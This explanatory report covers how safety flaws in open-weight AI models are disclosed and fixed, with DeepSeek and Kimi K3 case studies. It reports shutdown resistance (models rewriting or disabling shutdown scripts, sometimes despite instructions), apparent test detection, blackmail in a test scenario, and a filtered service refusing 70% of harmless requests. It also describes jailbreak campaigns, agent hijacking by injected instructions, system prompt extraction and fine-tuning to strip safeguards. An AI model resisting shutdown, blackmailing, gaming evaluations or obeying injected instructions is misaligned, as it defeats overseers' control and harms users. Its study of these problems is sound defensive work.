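# What happens after a safety flaw is published in an openly released AI model

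## What it takes to fix a model that people have already downloaded

Large language models compute text from their input using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is not, because users can reach it only through a service that someone else runs.

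Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but researchers regularly publish evidence that the refusals fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreaks are one type of flaw. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a model or system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Other examples are leaking private data and obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page.

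Ordinary software has an established routine for handling flaws, which usually ends with users installing a fix. That routine works poorly for open-weight models, largely because the people who downloaded them hold their own copies of the files.

### The path from maintainer to user

A checkpoint is one fixed set of trained parameters, stored as files. A model's maintainer is the company, laboratory or group that publishes it and could issue a changed version. Maintainers normally upload a checkpoint to a model hub, a website for downloading models, the best known of which is Hugging Face. Some people run the downloaded files on their own computers. Hosting companies load them onto servers and sell access to customers, who then don't need their own hardware. Application developers build chatbots or coding tools using their own copy or a host's. Others make derivatives by training the checkpoint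 further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. They often upload these derivatives to the hub, where other people download them.

Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, mapped these roles after a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub. They note that one company may hold several positions in the chain and that a step such as fine-tuning may happen repeatedly or never, so the chain is not strictly linear. Still, each party's options are fairly clear. The maintainer can publish new files and rewrite the model card, the page that documents the model. The hub can take a model down. A host can replace the checkpoint it serves, filter inputs and outputs, and close abusive accounts, and an application developer can do much the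 same within one product. Once someone has a copy on their own disk, only they can change it, and they can change any part of it.

A model's flaws can pass, along with its parameters, to the models built from it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, about 90%, derived from just 161 base models. A flaw in one of those 161 could appear in hundreds or thousands of others. Further training may weaken the flaw or make it worse, so each derivative needs its own test.

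Most models have no such reach, so how far a flaw spreads depends heavily on which checkpoint has it. Of 16,977 models on Hugging Face flagged as vulnerable, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found only 136 that had served as the base for another model, with a total of 419 derivatives. More of the flagged models, 657, were used in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts, and 1,239 of those applications used at least one.

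### The usual course of a software vulnerability

Software flaws are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a standard account from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

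Suppose a researcher finds that attackers can use a specially made file to take over a computer through a popular video player. The researcher writes privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer or many vendors share the faulty code. The vendor reproduces the problem, ranks it against its other work, then writes and tests a patch. The vulnerability gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public system that gives each software vulnerability a unique number and records the affected products. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign that number, and only within a defined scope. A public advisory then lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem. Finally, users install the update.

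CERT/CC divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Small open-source projects can follow the same process. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a way to receive reports, a private place to develop patches, a contact at a CVE Numbering Authority and a list of people to notify before the public.

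Releasing a patch is a middle step in fixing a flaw, because a vulnerable computer stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch. CERT/CC observes that companies running software as an online service can usually get a fix to most customers quickly. Installed software takes longer because the customer has to act, and some internet-connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement. A downloaded checkpoint is more like one of these devices than like an online service.

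### The same steps for a model

The first difficulty is reporting the flaw privately. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

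Every host of an open-weight model runs its own copy, so hosts need to hear about a flaw as well as the maintainer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website intended to help with this. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one form, and the site can send the report to model developers, hosting platforms, government agencies and independent coordinators.

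Confirming the flaw is harder too. The engineer at the video player company can open the file, watch the program fail and find the lines of code responsible. But a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a compliant answer under a given attack. That figure depends on which requests they chose, how they ran the model and who judged the answers. If retraining lowers the rate from 80% to 10%, the model still complies with one harmful test request in ten, a failure rate few people would accept in a software patch.

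*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software patches, most of which change a few lines, with repairs to a model, where no clear link connects particular parameters to particular behaviour. Cheap fixes, such as a little extra training, are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues argue that retraining the model from scratch is the only way to be certain of removing a flaw, but this is too expensive to do for every discovery, and even a retrained model may produce unsafe output.

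This is compatible with the claim that companies can usually fix a jailbreak if "fix" means something different in each case. A company that runs its own service can put a filter in front of the model, or block one attack, without removing the underlying weakness. Zingg and colleagues want the weakness itself removed from parameters that other people will have copies of.

The next step is to publish an advisory. Software advisories can name affected versions because version 4.2 of a program is the same everywhere. A model checkpoint is just as fixed, but its derivatives have their own names and parameters, and a list of them would be out of date almost immediately. People also disagree about whether a jailbreak should get a CVE number at all.

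Fixing a model differs most from fixing other software at deployment, because app stores and automatic updaters deliver software patches and models have no established equivalent. Zingg and colleagues note that people may run a model offline and never learn of a new version, or may have altered their copy so that the new version breaks what they built. A team that fine-tuned the old checkpoint would have to repeat that work on the new one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Their framework comes partly from industry, since Z.AI, the Chinese maintainer of the GLM models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

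### Hosted services and downloaded copies

Many maintainers offer the same model both as a download and as a service on their own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a maintainer has over the hosted version: monitoring use, limiting it, revoking access, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and shutting the model down. The maintainer has none of these controls over downloaded copies.

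*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between fixing a hosted model and fixing one that people can download. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered only as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

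A developer can quickly fix a system it hosts itself. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Part of the attack used conventional software weaknesses, so this example doesn't show how quickly a developer can retrain a model.

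Other companies that host an open-weight model can change their service as quickly as the maintainer can change its own, but the maintainer cannot make them do it. A published jailbreak may therefore stop working on the maintainer's website while it still works through another host and on every downloaded copy. Anyone who tests only the website could easily conclude, wrongly, that the maintainer had fixed the model.

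### What a maintainer can do

Responses to a published flaw differ mainly in what they change and in what people who already have the model must do to benefit.

| Response | What the maintainer does | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service changed | Replaces the model or adds safeguards on its own servers | None |
| Revised checkpoint | Publishes new parameters for the same model | None until the holder downloads them |
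| Changed successor model | Releases a later model, with its own checkpoint, that behaves differently on the flaw | None unless the holder moves to the new model |
| Companion filter | Publishes a separate model that screens inputs or outputs | None until the holder installs it and keeps it running |
| Corrected documentation | Describes the flaw or its limits in the model card or other guidance | None, though a holder who reads it can take precautions |
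| Withdrawal | Removes the model from the place where it offered it | None; the copy still runs |
| Public reply only | Comments on the finding, or disputes it, and changes nothing else | None |
| No visible response | Nothing that an outsider can find | None |

A maintainer may do several of these at once. A successor model is the hardest to interpret. Companies often release new models for commercial reasons, and a later model may resist a published attack because of the report, because of general improvements in training, or because the attack happened to suit the old model. Unless the maintainer explains the change, a better test result shows only that the new model behaves differently.

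"No visible response" describes only the public record. The maintainer may have quietly changed its hosted service, added the reported attack to the training data for its next model, or reviewed the report and judged it wrong. Some work on safeguards takes place in private. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the British government body works directly with companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. The maintainer may also have turned its attention to other things, which CERT/CC has found is often why a party to a disclosure goes quiet.

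There is less uncertainty about the downloadable files, because anyone can compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hash of an earlier download. If the two match, the maintainer has not changed that checkpoint, though it may have done other things. Users cannot check a hosted service this way. A user who hears nothing also cannot act on a private repair to someone else's server, so for that user a silent response is much the same as no response.

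### Why a fix mostly protects willing users

A model picks up most of its knowledge in its first and largest round of training. Safety training usually comes later and mainly changes how the model responds to requests, leaving much of that knowledge in place. Anyone who has the model's parameters can train it further and reverse those changes. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. They add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who has installed a fix can accidentally undo it.

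Researchers have tried to build safety training that resists hostile retraining, with limited success so far. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of it when someone other than their inventors attacks them. Even if a method resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. A filter released alongside the model is even easier to defeat, because the person running the model can leave it switched off.

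Keeping hazardous material out of the training data looks more durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. But this has to be done before the model is trained, so it can improve a successor but can't fix a checkpoint that has already been released.

The largest open-weight models are harder to misuse because retraining or even running them takes expensive hardware and some skill. Tse and colleagues accept this but point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for people without the skill to do it themselves. Hubs can remove these derivatives, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

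Installing a patch for most software protects the person who installs it and leaves attackers with one fewer target. Zingg and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are different, because the victim of a weapon built with a model's help may never have used the model, and the person building the weapon has no reason to install a less helpful version. Widespread adoption of the revised checkpoint by careful users therefore wouldn't reduce that danger.

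Releasing a fixed model does little to stop determined misusers, who could keep the old checkpoint even if the new one were impossible to tamper with. But a great many users want the model's safeguards to work, and they benefit from a fix much as software users do, provided they hear about it and install it. A school that runs a homework assistant wants the refusals to hold when a pupil tests them. A company whose assistant reads web pages is itself the victim if a hidden instruction takes over the assistant. Companion filters can also help these users, since Tse and colleagues credit them with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated attackers.

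## DeepSeek: a published jailbreak that still worked on a later model

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, offers its main language models both as downloads and as a hosted service. People use the hosted service through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. DeepSeek's record therefore helps distinguish flaws that persist because people have already downloaded the model from flaws that persist because nobody fixed them.

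In May 2026, researchers found that a jailbreak posted on social media for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. By then, outsiders had been reporting weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models for more than a year.

### The first tests of R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a small fraction of the cost. By the end of the month, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1's safeguards.

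Cisco's team drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would get R1 to comply. It found one every time, an attack success rate of 100%, and the assessment cost less than $50. The team set the model's randomness to zero so the results could be repeated, and people helped check that the jailbreaks had worked.

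The sample was only 50 requests, so although all 50 succeeded, the true rate across all 400 behaviours could plausibly be as low as about 94%. A request also counted as a success if any of the program's attempts worked, so the result reflects what a persistent attacker with a good tool could do. It doesn't show much about how often someone who asks once would succeed.

R1 was also closer to its competitors than the headline figure suggested. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 had the worst score, but at least one of these models came close.

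Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged the model's safety. The test could not establish this because it compared finished models that differed in many other ways. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation from a reader who commented on the post, that DeepSeek had put little work into safety to begin with. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI applications, and its post urged companies to buy this kind of protection from third parties.

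DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Dyos (2025) for *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*. SecurityWeek reported around the same time that other security firms had found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks that had long been public and that other developers had already dealt with. The problem found in V4-Pro in 2026 was therefore already visible in R1.

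In February 2025, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, attacked R1 in a different way, by fine-tuning it. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that the group removed R1's safeguards without lowering the quality of the model's answers. The same kind of attack worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, even though their weights are private, because the companies that made them sold customers access to fine-tuning.

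### The US government's tests of three DeepSeek models

DeepSeek released a revised R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025 and another model, V3.1, that August. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared both of them and the original R1 with four American models. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. It still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from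 the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The drop from Cisco's 100% to CAISI's 94% isn't evidence of progress, because the two teams used different requests and attacks. CAISI's ranking is better evidence that the revised checkpoint improved on the original, but a model that complies 94% of the time under a common attack offers its users very little protection.

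*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded checkpoints instead of using the company's API. The 94% therefore applies to the model when people run it themselves with no added safeguards. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so the testers must have used hosted services, which may include filters. Those filters may explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%.

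The evaluation also had a political purpose. It came out of a White House plan that told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its release to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This doesn't justify dismissing the figures, especially since Cisco had found something similar, but it makes tests by people outside the US government more valuable.

### DeepSeek's own account of the risk

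DeepSeek discussed these risks publicly in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025) summarises the safety material. R1 and the earlier V3 scored slightly above average on six standard safety benchmarks. But when DeepSeek removed its external "risk control" system, R1 was rated "relatively unsafe" on an internal test of 1,120 questions. Jailbreaks sharply raised the rate of harmful answers from every model DeepSeek tested, and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were the most vulnerable.

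tech360.tv attributes the vulnerability of R1 and Qwen2.5 to their being open-source. That explains why anyone can remove the external controls, but not why jailbreaks work so well on the models. A jailbreak works on a given model in the same way whether or not the public can download the parameters.

DeepSeek accepted that open release creates a risk of misuse, and advised developers who use open models in their services to "adopt comparable risk control measures". Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* describes DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. The disclosure was documentation, in the terms used for maintainers' responses, and left the repair to whoever was running the model. It appeared in a scientific journal eight months after R1's release, and a small company building a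 chatbot on R1 would be unlikely to see it there.

That same month, a Chinese technical standards body linked to the country's internet regulator gave a similar warning in an update to its AI Safety Governance Framework. tech360.tv quotes it as saying that open release of foundation models will "widen their impact and complicate repairs", because a model's flaws pass into the applications that others build on it.

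Open release also lets outsiders try to fix the flaw. They could not have done this with a model available only through its maker's API. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a derivative called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports that Huawei describes it as blocking nearly all common threats and resisting jailbreaks better. But R1-Safe did not make DeepSeek's later models safer.

### The V3.2 jailbreak and V4-Pro

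DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, and someone posted a jailbreak for it on social media. In April 2026 the company released a preview of V4-Pro, a considerably stronger model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation covered capabilities and cost but included no jailbreak results.

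FAR.AI published its own test ten days later, on 11 May, in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers gave V4-Pro harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every time they asked directly, but almost always complied when they used any of three jailbreaks.

| Attack | Origin | Attacker's time | Success rate across domains |
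|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Posted on social media for V3.2 and reused unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second jailbreak | Prepared for the test | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third jailbreak | Prepared for the test | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

No individual domain fell below 98%. None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning, and the reused one needed only an ordinary user message. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers noticeably worse, which limits the harm, but Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

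The team's account is a short blog post that does not give the number of requests or explain how the team graded the answers. The team also did not run the same attacks on other models or measure whether a beginner could have done anything dangerous with the answers. These gaps would matter if the success rate were 60%, but they are unlikely to change the main finding because three separate attacks all succeeded at least 99% of the time.

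V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request in the test, so DeepSeek had evidently trained it to recognise such requests or put a filter in front of it that did. A customer who tried a few obviously dangerous questions before adopting the model would have seen it refuse them all, and might well have concluded that its safeguards were good.

### Why open weights do not explain the result

Struppek and colleagues present the reused jailbreak as a danger of open release. They argue that maintainers cannot patch downloaded checkpoints, so a working jailbreak can be misused indefinitely once someone shares it. This is true of downloaded copies, but they sent every request in their test to DeepSeek's official API, so every harmful answer came from a server that DeepSeek controlled.

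DeepSeek had two chances to deal with the V3.2 jailbreak. It could have trained V4-Pro to resist it before release, when no one else had a copy of the model. After release, it could have screened API requests for the jailbreak's text, since an attack that people reuse word for word is about the easiest kind to recognise. Attackers would soon have reworded it to get past the filter, but the filter would at least have stopped people from copying and pasting the post.

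Developers can also protect hosted models more thoroughly. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reusable jailbreak for each of four hosted models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. None of the four was a DeepSeek model. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break even though their makers controlled every copy, so a company that can fix a model does not always do so.

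Open weights may still have mattered indirectly. Filters on an API cost money and sometimes block legitimate requests, and a company might see little point in them if anyone turned away can download the same model without them. This argument is weaker for V4-Pro, because few casual misusers have the money or skill to run it themselves. According to NIST, CAISI ran it on data-centre chips in the cloud. Many misusers would have had to use DeepSeek's API or another company's, and a filter there would have put off at least some of them.

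### Whether anyone told DeepSeek

There is no public evidence that anyone reported the V3.2 jailbreak to DeepSeek. Struppek and colleagues call it a known vulnerability, but they document only that someone had posted it on social media. They do not say whether that person contacted the company, or whether FAR.AI did so before publishing its results.

DeepSeek could have received a report. By September 2026 its website had a link for reporting security issues by email, which is more than many AI vendors offer. It had also answered CERT/CC about other jailbreaks in 2025, though it distinguished those jailbreaks from architectural vulnerabilities. The staff who read the emails might not treat a jailbreak as a security issue.

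If nobody told DeepSeek about the jailbreak, the company is only partly excused. The jailbreak was public and targeted DeepSeek's own then-current model, and an employee could have tried it on V4-Pro in a few minutes. It is reasonable to expect a maintainer to test a new model against attacks already circulating for the previous one. DeepSeek may not have run this test, may have run it and released the model anyway, or may have tried a fix that failed. The public evidence is consistent with all three.

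### Two problems that DeepSeek fixed after a report

DeepSeek has acted quickly on other reports. In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz found one of the company's databases open to the internet. CyberScoop reports that the database required no login and exposed more than a million lines of internal data, including users' chat histories and the secret keys that programs use to access DeepSeek's services. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz found the database within minutes of starting to look, and anyone else who found it could have taken full control of its operations. DeepSeek secured it within hours of hearing from Wiz.

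Around the same time, researchers got DeepSeek's chatbot to reveal its full system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's message. SecurityWeek reports that DeepSeek fixed this flaw too after being notified.

The exposed database was very easy to fix. Customers' chats clearly should not have been open to strangers, so there was no policy to debate. DeepSeek alone owned the server and could close off access without customers having to install anything. Wiz or anyone else could then check that the data was no longer reachable. Confirming that a jailbreak has been fixed is rarely as simple, and retraining a model to remove one may change how it handles legitimate questions.

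The system prompt leak is more like the V4-Pro case, because the researchers got the model to reveal something it was supposed to withhold. DeepSeek still blocked that method on its own service. People running R1 themselves had nothing to fix, since they write their own system prompts.

The hosted V4-Pro shared most of the features that made the earlier problems fixable. It had a single owner, it ran on servers the owner could change, and a specific input reliably produced the bad result. But there is no record of anyone telling DeepSeek about the jailbreak. That difference may explain why the company acted in early 2025 and apparently did not act on the V3.2 jailbreak, but two fixes are too few to be sure. Alternatively, DeepSeek may care more about leaks of its own and its customers' data than about harmful answers.

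The downloaded copies of V4-Pro had no single owner or central server, so a report to DeepSeek could not have fixed them in the same way.

### FAR.AI's policy on disclosure

FAR.AI's stated policy, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, is to disclose vulnerabilities to developers who can patch them and to share "unpatched or unpatchable vulnerabilities" with the wider community. Sharing the latter publicly makes sense. If a flaw will remain in thousands of copies whatever the maintainer does, the companies running those copies need to know about it, and secrecy would leave them exposed without making a fix more likely.

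DeepSeek could patch V4-Pro on its API but not in the downloaded copies, so the model fell under both halves of the policy. Every flaw is unpatched until its maintainer hears about it, so a loose reading of "unpatched" in the policy would permit publishing almost anything without notice.

Publishing the reused jailbreak's success rate added little danger, since the jailbreak was already public. The case for private notice is stronger for the two attacks that FAR.AI's team prepared itself. The post described the general strategy of each but did not include the full text. A few days' warning would have given DeepSeek and other hosts a chance to protect their APIs before anyone read about the attacks. The post does not mention whether FAR.AI gave such a warning.

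FAR.AI has seen encouraging results after telling developers first. It once told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful things. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that later versions did this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Those companies were releasing new models anyway, so the disclosure may not have caused all of the improvement. Even so, sending an email takes little effort. The most sensible policy for an open-weight model is probably to notify the maintainer and the main hosts in every case, wait a short, fixed time, and then publish so that everyone running a copy benefits.

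### What DeepSeek has released since

DeepSeek does not appear to have published a reply to FAR.AI's test, and FAR.AI had not updated its post as of late November 2026. No one seems to have published a test of the V3.2 jailbreak on a newer DeepSeek model, although the company has changed its models several times since May.

On 13 August DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro, called V4-Pro-0813. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek promoted it as much better at agent tasks. DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that had written a risk framework with DeepSeek's rival Z.AI, to evaluate it against the April version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two organisations agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek did not review or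 veto the findings.

Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April one. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, the August version's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, to about 60 or below in every area of risk. Additional guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, though Concordia AI warns that it often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

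These results suggest that DeepSeek improved the checkpoint between April and August, but that determined attackers could still get past its safeguards. They don't show whether FAR.AI's findings prompted the improvement. DeepSeek commissioned an outside test and let the tester publish unwelcome results, which is its most substantial public step on the subject. According to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026), the company did not respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment on the report.

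By the time the assessment appeared, DeepSeek had moved its own customers to a different model. DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that it was phasing out V4-Pro, and that from 14 September its API would answer all V4-Pro requests with the new V4.1-Flash, without customers having to do anything. The company gave performance, cost and speed as its reasons and did not mention safety. The switch shows that DeepSeek can replace a hosted model with four days' notice. But anyone who had downloaded the April version of V4-Pro still had the model that FAR.AI had tested. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) therefore treats Concordia AI's findings as a problem mainly for companies that host models themselves.

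In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested other behaviour in an updated version of V4.1-Flash, running 34 evaluations of how V4.1 Flash-1017 acts as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them. It still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek did not immediately comment on that report either.

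The hosting company Prime Intellect reports in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) that V4.1-Flash refused 98 of 100 harmful requests from one standard collection, 304 of 313 from another and 198 of 240 from HarmBench. Like V4-Pro's perfect score on direct requests, these results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist a jailbreak.

Prime Intellect measured them because an intruder had replaced the copy on its servers with a publicly available derivative altered to remove its refusals. The altered model refused one request from the first collection, two from the second and none from HarmBench, and it did as well as the original on tests of ability. It answered customers for just over two days. Prime Intellect then issued a numbered security advisory, contacted every affected customer and recommended that those who had relied on the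 model's refusals review its output from that period.

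## Kimi K3: a warning before the weights were released, and a changed successor

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened its Kimi K3 model to customers as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then the public had no copies, so Moonshot could still have changed the model or withheld the weights. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

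### The joint assessment of 23 July

The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US centre that had also tested DeepSeek's models. They gave K3 two kinds of hacking task (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

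The second task was to attack "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the model a way into the network and left it to work alone.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
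| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of the simulated network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

The 76.2% comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 kept long attacks going more reliably than earlier open-weight models, but did not carry its vulnerability research through to a proven security impact.

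K3 completed the full attack once, which shows that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself after someone had given it access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. K3 was therefore a moderate danger in July, but open models don't lag behind closed ones for long. According to Import AI (2026), AISI had just estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them.

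The testers wrote much less about safeguards. They found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' maximum ability, so the table compares ability and can't show whose safeguards were better. They also published no refusal rate. Companies regularly pay people to attack their own networks, and a model that refused all such work would be useless for it. K3's attempts to attack a test network are therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than attempts to attack a named hospital would be.

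Readers could easily miss that the assessment was a warning. Its first finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the best models, and Shen's headline the next day repeated that. It contained no recommendations for Moonshot or for anyone planning to download the weights, and no information on whether either institute had contacted the company. Even after the institutes updated the page on 12 August, it still described the weights as due by 27 July.

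### The release went ahead on time

On 27 July, less than seven hours before the scheduled release, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face release page, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed 1,821 people waiting for a notification and did not mention the assessment. Moonshot published the weights that day (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks were among the other companies that had prepared to host K3 from the first day, according to a report in the Chinese business press, *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026). Any change Moonshot later made to its own service, even soon after the release, would therefore have missed many of the model's users.

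There is no sign that Moonshot changed the model between the assessment and the release. Outsiders could not check by comparing file hashes, because they had no earlier files. Four days is very little time to retrain and retest a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could more easily have postponed the release or published a companion filter with the weights, but it did not postpone, and nobody reports that it published a filter.

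Kimi K3's licence attaches conditions. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes it as custom, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls it restrictive. A licence may give a company grounds to sue, but it doesn't affect how the model answers.

### A filter that downloaders did not get

In August, Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research compared Moonshot's hosted K3 with the published weights (Agarwal, 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*). Agarwal ran one set of tests through Moonshot's service, which had a filter in front of the model, and the other on the official weights, which the hosting company Together ran without such a filter.

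| Result | Moonshot's service | Published weights on Together |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in a scenario that tempts the model to use it | 4% | 22–26% |
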